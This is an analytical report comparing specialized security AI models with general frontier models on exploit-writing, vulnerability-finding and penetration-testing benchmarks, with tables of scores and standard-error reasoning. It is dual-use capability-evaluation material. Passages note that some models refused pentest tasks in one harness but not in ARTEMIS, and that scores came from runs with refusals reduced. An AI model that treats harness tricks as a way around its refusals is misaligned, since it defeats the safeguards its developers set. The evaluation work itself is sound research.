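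Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as post-training grew. The company traced this to security content scattered through its general data and security tasks among its many reinforcement learning tasks. It then measured how removing both affected results on an internal test. In this test, an agent gets the source code, the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must build a working exploit with the usual defenses on.

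A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%.

The released model's score suggests that most of the skill at this task comes from general ability. The version with security data scored 57 points above K3, and 48 of those points remained after Moonshot removed the data. A model that is good at reading code, forming a plan and testing it can apparently do well on exploits with little training on them.

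The 9.5-point drop after removing the security data may be noise. All four published scores fit a test of 21 tasks, on which the version with security data solved 19, the released model 17, K3 7 and DeepSeek 18. Larger tests would also fit. If there were only 21 tasks, the drop is a difference of two tasks, with a standard error of nearly 11 points. Moonshot would have needed over 100 tasks for a gap this size to reach two standard errors. The difference between K3 and the released model is much less likely to be noise, at 3.6 standard errors even with 21 tasks.

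However, allowing three attempts makes the gap look smaller than it is. If all the tasks were equally hard, scores of 90.5% and 81% would correspond to about 54% and 43% on a single attempt.

The comparison with K3 can't show which change made the new model better. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once. The company also reworked its training software and the way it checks tasks. Any of these changes could have contributed to the 48 points. The removal also didn't produce a model with no security training, since K3.1 Pro is built on K3 and probably kept much of what K3 had learned. It would also be hard to filter security data from ordinary debugging data, which teaches some of the same skills.

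Outside tests of K3 support the low starting point. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American and British governments' AI testing institutes assessed its ability to build exploits. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. By November the released K3.1 Pro had solved 12 labs on BB Arena, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its remaining ability isn't limited to Moonshot's own test.

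K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's long coding tasks, which require tool use, compared with 55.95% for K3, and Moonshot reports on its blog that gains were consistent in every domain. Training on many domains together therefore doesn't seem to have made the model forget older skills. This training is a form of replay, on a scale that few makers of small specialists could afford.

The experiment leaves open whether security data helps or hurts a model's other abilities. Moonshot had two versions of the same model, one trained with the data and one without, but the published comparison covers only exploits. Scores for both versions on the long coding tasks would show whether the security data reduced, improved or did not affect general ability.

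## Security products and the software around the model

Security companies often claim that specialized AI beats frontier models, and some of their results are impressive. But most of the evidence concerns specialized systems, which usually run on general models. *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, by the Prague-based security startup AISLE, combines evidence about specialized models with evidence about specialized systems. AISLE bases part of its argument on fine-tuned models such as CyberPal 2.0, whose 20-billion-parameter version came first at matching flaws to their CWE types. The rest relies on AISLE's own record of more than 275 entries in the CVE list, 30 of them critical. Those came from a system that can run on many different models.

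Let s(w, h) be the score of a model with weights w in harness h. When a vendor compares its product with a rival model in some other harness, the gap is

s(w₁, h₁) − s(w₂, h₂) = [s(w₁, h₁) − s(w₂, h₁)] + [s(w₂, h₁) − s(w₂, h₂)].

The first bracket is the effect of the weights and the second is the effect of the harness. Separating them requires a third score, from running the rival model in the vendor's harness.

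### AISLE and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described several serious flaws it had found in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, gave the relevant code to small or cheap models. All eight models detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied on a subtler flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning, while Qwen3-32B classified the code as safe.

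None of the eight models was specialized for security, so the test shows that recognizing a flaw can take little general ability, but it doesn't measure the effect of security training.

Fort concludes that capability is "jagged", with no single model best at every security task. These tests are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be right, because each test uses a single piece of code. In a third test, a short Java exercise, OpenAI's o4-mini was right in one of three tries and Qwen3-32B in three of four. When answers vary this much between tries, chance would change the models' ranking from test to test even if one model were better at everything.

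After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the flawed version flagged the function, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but a model that wrongly flagged the corrected code 30% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting all three of those runs right.

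A false positive rate of 67% would make a model's reports nearly useless in a real codebase. If 1% of functions were vulnerable, as in the SuperIntel example, only 1.5% of the reports would be real even if the model caught every flaw. The true share is probably higher, because ordinary code should be easier to recognize as safe than a function that somebody has just repaired.

The most common objection was that Fort had removed the need to search for the vulnerabilities. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding a needle in a haystack. Fort had already partly conceded this by calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. The prompts also often contained hints.

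Fort replies that the harness should narrow the search. Fort says Anthropic's own process ranks a project's files by how interesting they look and runs many copies of the model, each on a different file. Fort also built nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple scanner, and ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel. AISLE says the scanner found the same flaw at up to 600 times lower cost, along with new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed and patched.

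This answers the narrow objection well, since a program can give a cheap model every piece of code in turn. But the hard part then becomes sorting the results. How much money the scan saved depends on how many false alarms someone had to read, and for the rediscovered flaw, Fort already knew which report to look for.

### Counting credited flaws

Skeptics of Mythos widely cited Fort's tests, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. In a comment on that essay, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments" from AISLE's product, which has a much stronger record.

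In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort compares the flaws found by AISLE and Anthropic. Each had three credited flaws in the same FreeBSD release cycle. AISLE found its three after FreeBSD had patched the flaw that Anthropic used as its showcase. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web, AISLE had five credits and Anthropic had one, for a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. A Mythos scan of curl, a file-transfer tool on billions of devices, produced five "confirmed" issues, but curl's maintainers accepted only one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. AISLE later found six more in curl.

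These counts are good evidence that AISLE's system finds real flaws in heavily examined code, but weak evidence that it does so better than Mythos, because nobody controlled for effort. AISLE had been scanning such projects since mid-2025, and 15 of its 20 credited OpenSSL flaws came in releases before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic may have looked at less of the code, and Fort acknowledges that either company may have findings it hasn't yet disclosed. A fair test would give both systems the same code, budget and deadline.

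Outsiders also can't tell how much fine-tuning contributes to AISLE's results without scores for the tuned and untuned models in its harness. Fort says AISLE can run on open models that security professionals have "fine-tuned and scaffolded with care", so some of these may be specialists. But AISLE has also used general models, including Anthropic's. Fort claims only to match Mythos at finding flaws, and says Mythos is probably much stronger in general.

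General models in a suitable harness can apparently do some of this work. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* describes how the security engineer Niels Provos used a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to replicate the kind of findings Mythos had made.

### TrendAI's entry on CyberGym

TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* provides the clearest example of a system score beside model scores. In August 2026, the security company's system, AESIR, scored 97.0% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known memory errors, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. AESIR's 12.5-point lead over Sol has a standard error of about 1 point, so it is too large to be due to chance.

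AESIR's results don't favor specialized models either, because it uses seven general models from four providers, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6. The system calls a model only when conventional tools fail, and about 30% of its roughly 1,460 successes involved no language model call. Those successes came mainly from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash.

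AESIR also has a memory of over 15,500 inputs that worked before, covering more than 180 software projects, and reuses them on related tasks. CyberGym draws on 188 projects, so a success on one task can help with another from the same project. TrendAI built up its result over 60 rounds of development, spending about $6,000 on model fees. A model that starts each task fresh has neither advantage. If the 97% counts tasks solved in any of those rounds, it is closer to a pass@k score with a large k than to a single-attempt score.

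The result is still useful to a company that wants to reproduce memory errors cheaply. Reusing past work is sensible, and TrendAI reports that a minute of fuzzing sometimes replaced 18 minutes and $6 of AI work. But the result can't show how AESIR would do on unfamiliar software, where its store of inputs would help less.

TrendAI concludes more broadly that a better model is worth a few percentage points and "a better system is worth 50". Earlier CyberGym results make the claim about models hard to believe. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks in the original 2025 study, 67 points less than Sol. The harnesses and limits may have differed, but only an extraordinary harness could produce most of that gain without a better model. TrendAI says the systems just below AESIR, from Sangfor, Fudan University, Microsoft and Wiz, also run on frontier general models.

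### Changing one part at a time

Semgrep ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three harnesses to search for flaws that let one user reach another's records. Recall, the share of flaws found, varied by a factor of 6.5 across the harnesses. In the worst one, GPT-5.6 Sol did less well than Claude Mythos. Semgrep's tests with custom harnesses reached a recall of 72.2%. SuperIntel's structured testing method similarly improved Claude Code's results.

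Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more than the model, but in its own figures the two effects are nearly equal. Among the set-ups without a special harness, recall ranged from 6.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 38.2% with Claude Opus 5, a factor of 5.7. The size of either effect depends on which harnesses and models the tester includes, and Semgrep sells one of the harnesses. Semgrep also can't separate the effect of Mythos from that of its harness, because at the time of the test it could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product.

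XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, replaced the mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models in its own harness with GPT-5. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the success rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and that in a live trial the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

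OpenAI had found GPT-5 no better than its predecessor o3 on hacking puzzles. XBOW's harness evidently brought out a difference that OpenAI's tests had not, so the effect of a model's weights depends on the harness. However, De Moor and Ziegler report that early reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones in XBOW's system because they planned at length before looking at the target. One of them, DeepSeek R1, eventually produced an elaborate attack that got every address on the website wrong.

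Results kept improving with later models. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities in XBOW's test, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. (The 40% doesn't match the earlier success rate of 79%, so the benchmark had probably changed.) The miss rate fell by three quarters in about eight months, using only general models.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. Applying that reduction to the 18% above gives a miss rate of about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5's. With access to the source code, the reduction was 55%. But Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice after allowing for cost, because a cheaper model could keep working for longer.

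One of Ziegler's side results shows how a harness can favor a generally weaker model. XBOW had tuned the prompts for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 90.1% on a test of judging whether a command is safe to run on a customer's site. Opus 4.6 scored 81.2% and Mythos Preview 77.8%. If Haiku had been a company's own specialized model, the company could have advertised a 12-point win over Mythos.

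XBOW has published comparisons only between general models. It could also run a specialized security model and its base model in the same harness, which would test the effect of security training much better than any vendor's leaderboard position does.

### Fine-tuned models in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge came closer to including such a test. Teams in this two-year competition, which ended in August 2025, built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code and results of all seven finalists. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task.

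The AIxCC rules allowed teams to bring their own fine-tuned models, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its winning system. Only Team Atlanta did so. In *AIxCC finals* (2025), Trail of Bits, which came second, took this as a sign that Team Atlanta had "a good sense of where the security industry is heading".

According to Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve*, the fine-tuned model only chose which pieces of code to fetch. A general model, such as GPT-4.1, then wrote the patch. The team got the idea from a failure in the semifinal. On one flaw in the Nginx web server, only 5 of 20 patches compiled, because the model writing them had not been given two definitions from another file. With the definitions included, 18 of 20 compiled.

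Team Atlanta therefore trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to find such missing pieces. (Trail of Bits, relying on interviews, reported 7 billion.) The team used reinforcement learning on seven vulnerabilities. The model could request code over four rounds, and it earned a reward if the resulting patch compiled, fixed the flaw and left the program working.

At three points in training, the combination produced sound patches for 9, 11 and 10 of 18 vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta says the training significantly improved the choice of code, but gives no comparable score for the untrained Llama model, which it describes as already fair at the task. The team trained on one vulnerability at a time and reports that what the model had learned from earlier ones faded as it adapted to the next. This is direct evidence that narrow security training can erase other skills, in this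 case skills for the same job.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, but the fine-tuned model can't explain much of that gap because it supported only one of eight patching agents and handled only C code. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Georgia Tech, Team Atlanta's home university, attribute most of the gap to stability. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through all seven phases, while the second- and third-placed teams' systems stalled partway, possibly because one very large project filled their disks.

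Zhang and colleagues also ran simple tools on the same 63 planted vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions. Plain fuzzing triggered 34 of them, and Claude Code, running the general model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, patched 33. They estimate that a system applying such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models still helped, since six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed. About two-thirds of those were in tasks where the system was given the lines that had just changed, which fits the objection that much of the difficulty is knowing where to look.

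The competition couldn't have shown that engineering decides the outcome and model capability doesn't, although TrendAI cites it as proof of this. All seven teams could buy the same commercial models, and about 94% of their spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so differences in their results had to come from something other than access to models.

### The ARTEMIS trial

The most realistic test of a harness is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They gave the same job to six existing combinations of harness and model, and to two versions of their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to other agents and a separate stage checks their findings.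 Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

| Tester | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

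ARTEMIS with several models beat nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 scored 19.4, 38.6 or 53.2 depending on its harness, and much of that gap is probably due to how long each harness kept working. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, though Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten.

The advantage nearly disappeared on puzzles. With GPT-5 on Cybench, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, consistent with 18 and 17 of 37 tasks. A tester who used only puzzles would have concluded that the harness made no difference. Testing only on simulated networks could lead to the opposite error. Incalmo, the harness that took Claude Sonnet 4 from 3 simulated networks to 37, was run with GPT-5 on the real network, where it stalled early and found nothing. Claude Code and a fourth security harness, MAPTA, also found nothing because their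 models refused the task, although the same models didn't refuse inside ARTEMIS.

Lin and colleagues attribute the 42-point gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the models. But the higher-scoring version also used five supervising models instead of one, which is partly a change of harness. Each version ran once, so chance could also have contributed.

ARTEMIS's cost advantage is smaller than it first looks. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version, which uses GPT-5, came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59. People also submitted fewer false findings, and 80% of them found a serious flaw behind a graphical interface that ARTEMIS couldn't operate well. Conditions were easier than normal for both people and ARTEMIS, since the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would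 normally have blocked.

In a follow-up relevant to the dispute over AISLE's tests, Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS with GPT-5 hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. ARTEMIS found three of the four with the most detailed hints, but only one when given just the name of the machine. The sample is tiny, but the pattern suggests that ARTEMIS could often carry out attacks that it didn't try without hints.

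### What real attackers use

Lin and colleagues note that state-backed and financially motivated groups have begun to use AI in their operations, citing reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies mainly sell general models and can observe misuse of their own services, so such reports wouldn't cover an attacker running an open-weight model or a specialized model on private hardware.

Even a complete record of attackers' choices would be weak evidence of which models are most capable, because attackers can only use what they can get. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved defenders. General models can also be unavailable for this work. In raesene's *Pentest Tests*, OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on all six penetration-testing scenarios, and Claude Fable 5 refused all six. Price matters too, as XBOW found with Mythos, so a criminal may pick a cheap open-weight model while knowing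 that a stronger one exists.

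## How often later general models overtook earlier specialists

Of 18 specialist models with published scores beside general models, 12 were behind from the start, so later models had no lead to overturn. The other six led at first, but testers have compared only two of them with a later general model on the same test. Later general models overtook both on at least one test within three months.

### The counting rule

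A specialist enters the count if somebody has published its score beside those of general models on a test where it had to analyze code, write an exploit or attack a system. The rule leaves out tests of security knowledge, and it leaves out GPT-5.4-Cyber, which seems to have no public score. Each specialist counts once, on the test that its maker emphasized or, failing that, the one an outside tester used. It then falls into one of four classes:

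- Never led: a general model scored higher in the first published comparison.
- Overtaken: the specialist led that comparison, but a later general model has scored higher on the same test under comparable conditions.
- Still leads: at least one later general model has taken the test, and none has scored higher.
- Not retested: the specialist led, but no later general model has a comparable published score.

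The lag runs from the specialist's release to the release of the first general model that beat it, whenever the scores came out.

This rule favors specialists, since a lead counts even if the rivals were old or the margin was small enough to be due to chance. It may be unfair to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, whose first comparison in the table was with a newer-generation general model.

| Specialist | Test | Its score | Best general model in first comparison | Later general model | Class |
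|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackphyr (2024) | NetSecGame, three networks, no defender | 50% | GPT-4, 82% | – | Never led |
| Cyber-Zero-32B (2025) | 323 CTF tasks | 33.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 43.3% | – | Never led |
| CTF-Dojo-32B (2025) | 323 CTF tasks | 31.9% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 39.0% | – | Never led |
| Pentest-R1 (2025) | AutoPenBench, 33 tasks | 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9 | – | Never led |
| alias0 (May 2025) | 33 Cybench tasks | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7 | – | Never led |
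| alias1 (October 2025) | 33 Cybench tasks | 14 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 | – | Never led |
| alias2 (January 2026) | 33 Cybench tasks | 25 | Claude Opus 4.5, 27 | – | Never led |
| alias2-mini (March 2026) | 33 Cybench tasks | 16 | Claude Opus 4.5, 27 | – | Never led |
| Cisco's 8B exploit model (2026) | Draft exploits, grade out of 26 | 9.38 | o3, 16.96 | – | Never led |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (2026) | Cyber Model Arena | 74.9% | Gemini 4 Argon, 77.2% | – | Never led |
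| Warlock (tested November 2026) | BB Arena, 100 labs | 10 | Claude Opus 5, 22 | – | Never led |
| Necromicon (tested November 2026) | BB Arena, 100 labs | 7 | Claude Opus 5, 22 | – | Never led |
| xOffense (September 2025) | AutoPenBench, 33 tasks | 24 | Llama 3.1 405B, 10 | None | Not retested |
| VulnLLM-R (December 2025) | Labeled functions | Highest F1 | o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both lower | None | Not retested |
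| SuperIntel defense model (May 2026) | 150 labeled functions, F1 | 0.873 | Codex 5.3, 0.833 | None | Not retested |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (June 2026) | CyberGym | 85.6% | Claude Mythos 5, 83.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 84.5% | Still leads |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (August 2026) | ExploitGym | 32.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% | Overtaken after 24 days |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) | ExploitGym | 48.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% | None | Not retested |

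No published result seems to show a general model outperforming VulnLLM-R or SuperIntel's model on the specialist's own test data, but this is weak evidence that either specialist still leads. SuperIntel left VulnLLM-R out of its test, so nobody can rank VulnLLM-R against newer general models. SuperIntel's lead over Codex 5.3 was only about one standard error in accuracy, so a slightly better general model could easily erase it.

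Whether a later general model has overtaken GPT-5.5-Cyber depends on the test. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber still leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.1 points, but with a standard error of 1.3. On ExploitGym, a later general model, Astra, has certainly passed it. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber there, and Astra has since beaten GPT-5.6-Cyber by 10 points. This happened at most 73 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber's release, which OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) dates to June 22. Sol also did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on OpenAI's internal test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9, 17 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber's release.

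### GPT-5.6-Cyber's 24 days

In the clearest case of overtaking, the specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had barely been ahead of its base model, Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10, 2026. It scored 32.1% on ExploitGym's known flaws in OpenAI's November chart, and OpenAI gives 30.3% for Sol. If both models ran all 898 tasks once, the 1.8-point lead has a standard error of 2.2 points, so chance could explain it.

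OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which makes the lag 24 days. Astra scored 42.4%. Its lead of 10.3 points over GPT-5.6-Cyber is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to put down to luck. Let B be the score of the specialist's base model, S the specialist's own score and N the score of the newer general model. The newer model's lead is then

N − S = (N − B) − (S − B) = 12.1 − 1.8 = 10.3 points.

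In other words, the new generation added almost seven times as much as the specialization had.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, on November 5, 63 days after Astra. In the 87 days between the two cyber releases, the top ExploitGym score among OpenAI's models belonged to a specialist for 24 days and to a general model for 63.

These scores all come from runs with Astra's and Sol's refusals reduced. The ordinary version of Astra scored 0.0%, so a penetration tester who had only that version and GPT-5.6-Cyber would have had no reason to switch to Astra in September. The overtaking still matters to a risk assessor, who needs to know what a model can do when its refusals are reduced.

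Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench from the start. If OpenAI had emphasized that test instead, GPT-5.6-Cyber would be the thirteenth specialist in the "never led" class.

### General models on Cybench and CyberGym

Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, has the longest history. No single tester has covered that whole history, so the testing conditions change partway down the table.

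| General model | Released | Cybench score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | 40 tasks, plain shell |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 30% | 40 tasks, one attempt |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21% | 33 tasks, three attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 48% | 33 tasks, three attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% | 33 tasks, three attempts |
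| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 73% | 33 tasks, three attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 35 tasks, Anthropic's own test |

The apparent drop from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 is almost certainly due to the different set-ups. The four rows with 33 tasks are comparable because they all come from Alias Robotics. In those rows, the best score rose from 7 tasks to 27 in six months.

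An Anthropic model got a full score on Cybench in April 2026, so a specialist released since then can match the best general model's score but can't exceed it. It can only do better by solving the tasks faster or more cheaply. The last specialist in the count to be tested on Cybench was alias2-mini, a month before Anthropic's full score.

Live contests changed at about the same time, and their puzzles are new, so memorized solutions can't explain much of the change. At Insomni'hack, a contest in the 2025–26 season, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges, according to Macaulay and colleagues. The other three involved an eight-gigabyte file that organizers had to hand out physically, a game on a physical console, and talking the organizers into something in person. People still took part, so the result doesn't measure what a model can do alone.

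CyberGym gives a more useful picture, because no model has come close to a full score.

| General model | Released | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | August 2025 | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 66.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | 83.8% |
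| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 84.5% |

The two 2025 scores come from Wang and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 scored only 7.7% without extended reasoning. Anthropic published the scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Neowin and TrendAI report the last two. The harnesses and limits probably differ, but no plausible difference in software would explain a rise from 22% to over 80% in eight months.

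Progress then nearly stopped, with only 1.4 points between Mythos Preview and Sol. This helps explain why GPT-5.5-Cyber still leads on CyberGym but not on ExploitGym, where scores were still far below the maximum. At least 97.0% of CyberGym tasks can be solved, since TrendAI's system, which combines several general models with conventional tools, reached that score. TrendAI says most of the tasks it failed need extremely precise file formats, and knowing more about hacking may not help much with those.

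Astra is the obvious next model to compare, but OpenAI's launch results for it cover five cyber benchmarks and omit CyberGym. GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore keeps its place partly because nobody has published Astra's CyberGym score, the result most likely to displace it.

ExploitBench reached its limit too, when Astra scored 100%. OpenAI replaced it with a harder version built from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-6 Cyber 42.0%. If each flaw was attempted ten times, which would fit scores in half-point steps, the standard error of GPT-6 Cyber's 3-point lead would be about 5 points, even if all 200 attempts were independent. OpenAI says some of the flaws may not be exploitable under the test's rules, so the highest possible score may be well below 100%.

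### The BloombergGPT precedent

People who argue that specialized models outperform general ones often cite BloombergGPT, a language model for finance that Bloomberg announced on March 30, 2023. Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat the open general models GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM on four of five public financial tests.

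*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) later compared GPT-4's results on the same five tests with Bloomberg's. The table gives GPT-4's best score with any of the paper's prompts.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Sentiment of financial posts and headlines | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 |
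| Multi-step questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |
| Picking out names of people and organizations | 61 | 57 |

GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons. Bloomberg had not released its model, so Li and colleagues had to use Bloomberg's published scores, and the prompts and test samples weren't identical. Those differences could explain the 4-point gaps on headlines and names, but probably not the gaps of more than 30 points on news sentiment and company reports.

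OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, sixteen days before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, so this was not a case of a later general model overtaking a specialist. Under the rule above, and counting GPT-4 as a rival, BloombergGPT never led. It appeared to lead because its makers compared it with weaker models. xOffense's lead over GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B may have the same explanation, since GPT-5 was already out.

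Finance is also an imperfect guide to security, because in these tests a model reads a passage and answers, while an intrusion takes hours of work with tools. Li and colleagues found that small models trained for a single task still did better than GPT-4 in some cases. That finding applies better to small, efficient specialists that check one function at a time than to specialists meant to attack whole networks.

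### Why newer general models get ahead

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said it had not explicitly trained the model for hacking, and that the model's hacking abilities followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute has said something similar about general models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also fits this explanation, since it kept most of its gains in exploit-writing after the company removed security material from the new training.

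OpenAI's results for Astra support only a narrower version of this idea. The table shows some of Astra's cyber scores alongside its scores in other fields.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | 17.8% | 99.9% |
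| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a broad mix) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra was barely better than Sol at ordinary software engineering and on the broad index, but much better at reverse engineering, so greater general ability is too simple an explanation for its security gains. Its big gains outside security were in tasks where a model acts, sees the result and tries again, which is also how an agent works on an exploit. A general improvement at such tasks could have raised the cyber scores without any security training.

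Macaulay and colleagues suggest that the growth of context windows (the amount of text a model can hold at once) is another general cause. Players noticed a jump in AI performance on CTF puzzles in early 2026, and its timing matched this growth better than it matched the release of any one model. Early models could hold 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, often too few for a whole challenge. By early 2026, some could hold nearly a million. The model in xOffense was still limited to about 16,000.

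Alternatively, labs may now include security tasks in the training of their general models, as the developers of MiMo-V2.6 did. If Astra was trained this way, its advantage over specialists is partly that of one security-trained model over another. The comparison between labs gives this some support. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the broad index, above Astra, but only 30.4% on ExploitGym when Anthropic tested it with fewer safeguards. Something other than broad ability therefore separates the two on exploits. It could be security training, Astra's greater skill at interactive work, or a difference in how the two companies ran the test.

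Specialists may also lose because they start from older models. Nie and colleagues published VulnLLM-R in December 2025 but built it on a model from September 2024. Cyber-Zero, xOffense and Cisco's exploit model all use Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025. But an older base can't fully explain OpenAI's result, because GPT-5.6-Cyber's base was only 56 days older than Astra.

All three causes could be at work at once, but they make different predictions:

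- If hacking skill comes from general ability, a lab that trains two versions of a general model, with and without security data, should see only a small difference between them on new security tasks.
- If labs are moving security training into their general models, that difference should be large, and the extra gain from making a cyber variant should shrink with each generation.
- If old bases are the problem, the same security training on a newer base should bring back roughly the same lead.

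Moonshot has come closest to running the two-version experiment, though K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. There are three measurements of the gain from specialization, all on ExploitGym: 13.5 points over GPT-5.5, 1.8 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.1 over GPT-6 Astra. The first comes from an older version of OpenAI's test set-up and isn't comparable with the others. The rise from 1.8 to 6.1 is evidence against the idea that the benefit of specialization is shrinking, but the difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be chance. OpenAI may also have used different training each time.

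Running GPT-5.6-Cyber's exact training on Astra would be more informative than any of these figures. OpenAI could do that, but outsiders can't.

### Rebuilding the specialist on each new base

Proponents of specialists can reasonably argue that it matters little if later general models overtake older specialists, because a developer can repeat the specialist training on each new base model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. On this view, buyers should compare the newest specialist with the newest general model, and on ExploitGym the specialist does better.

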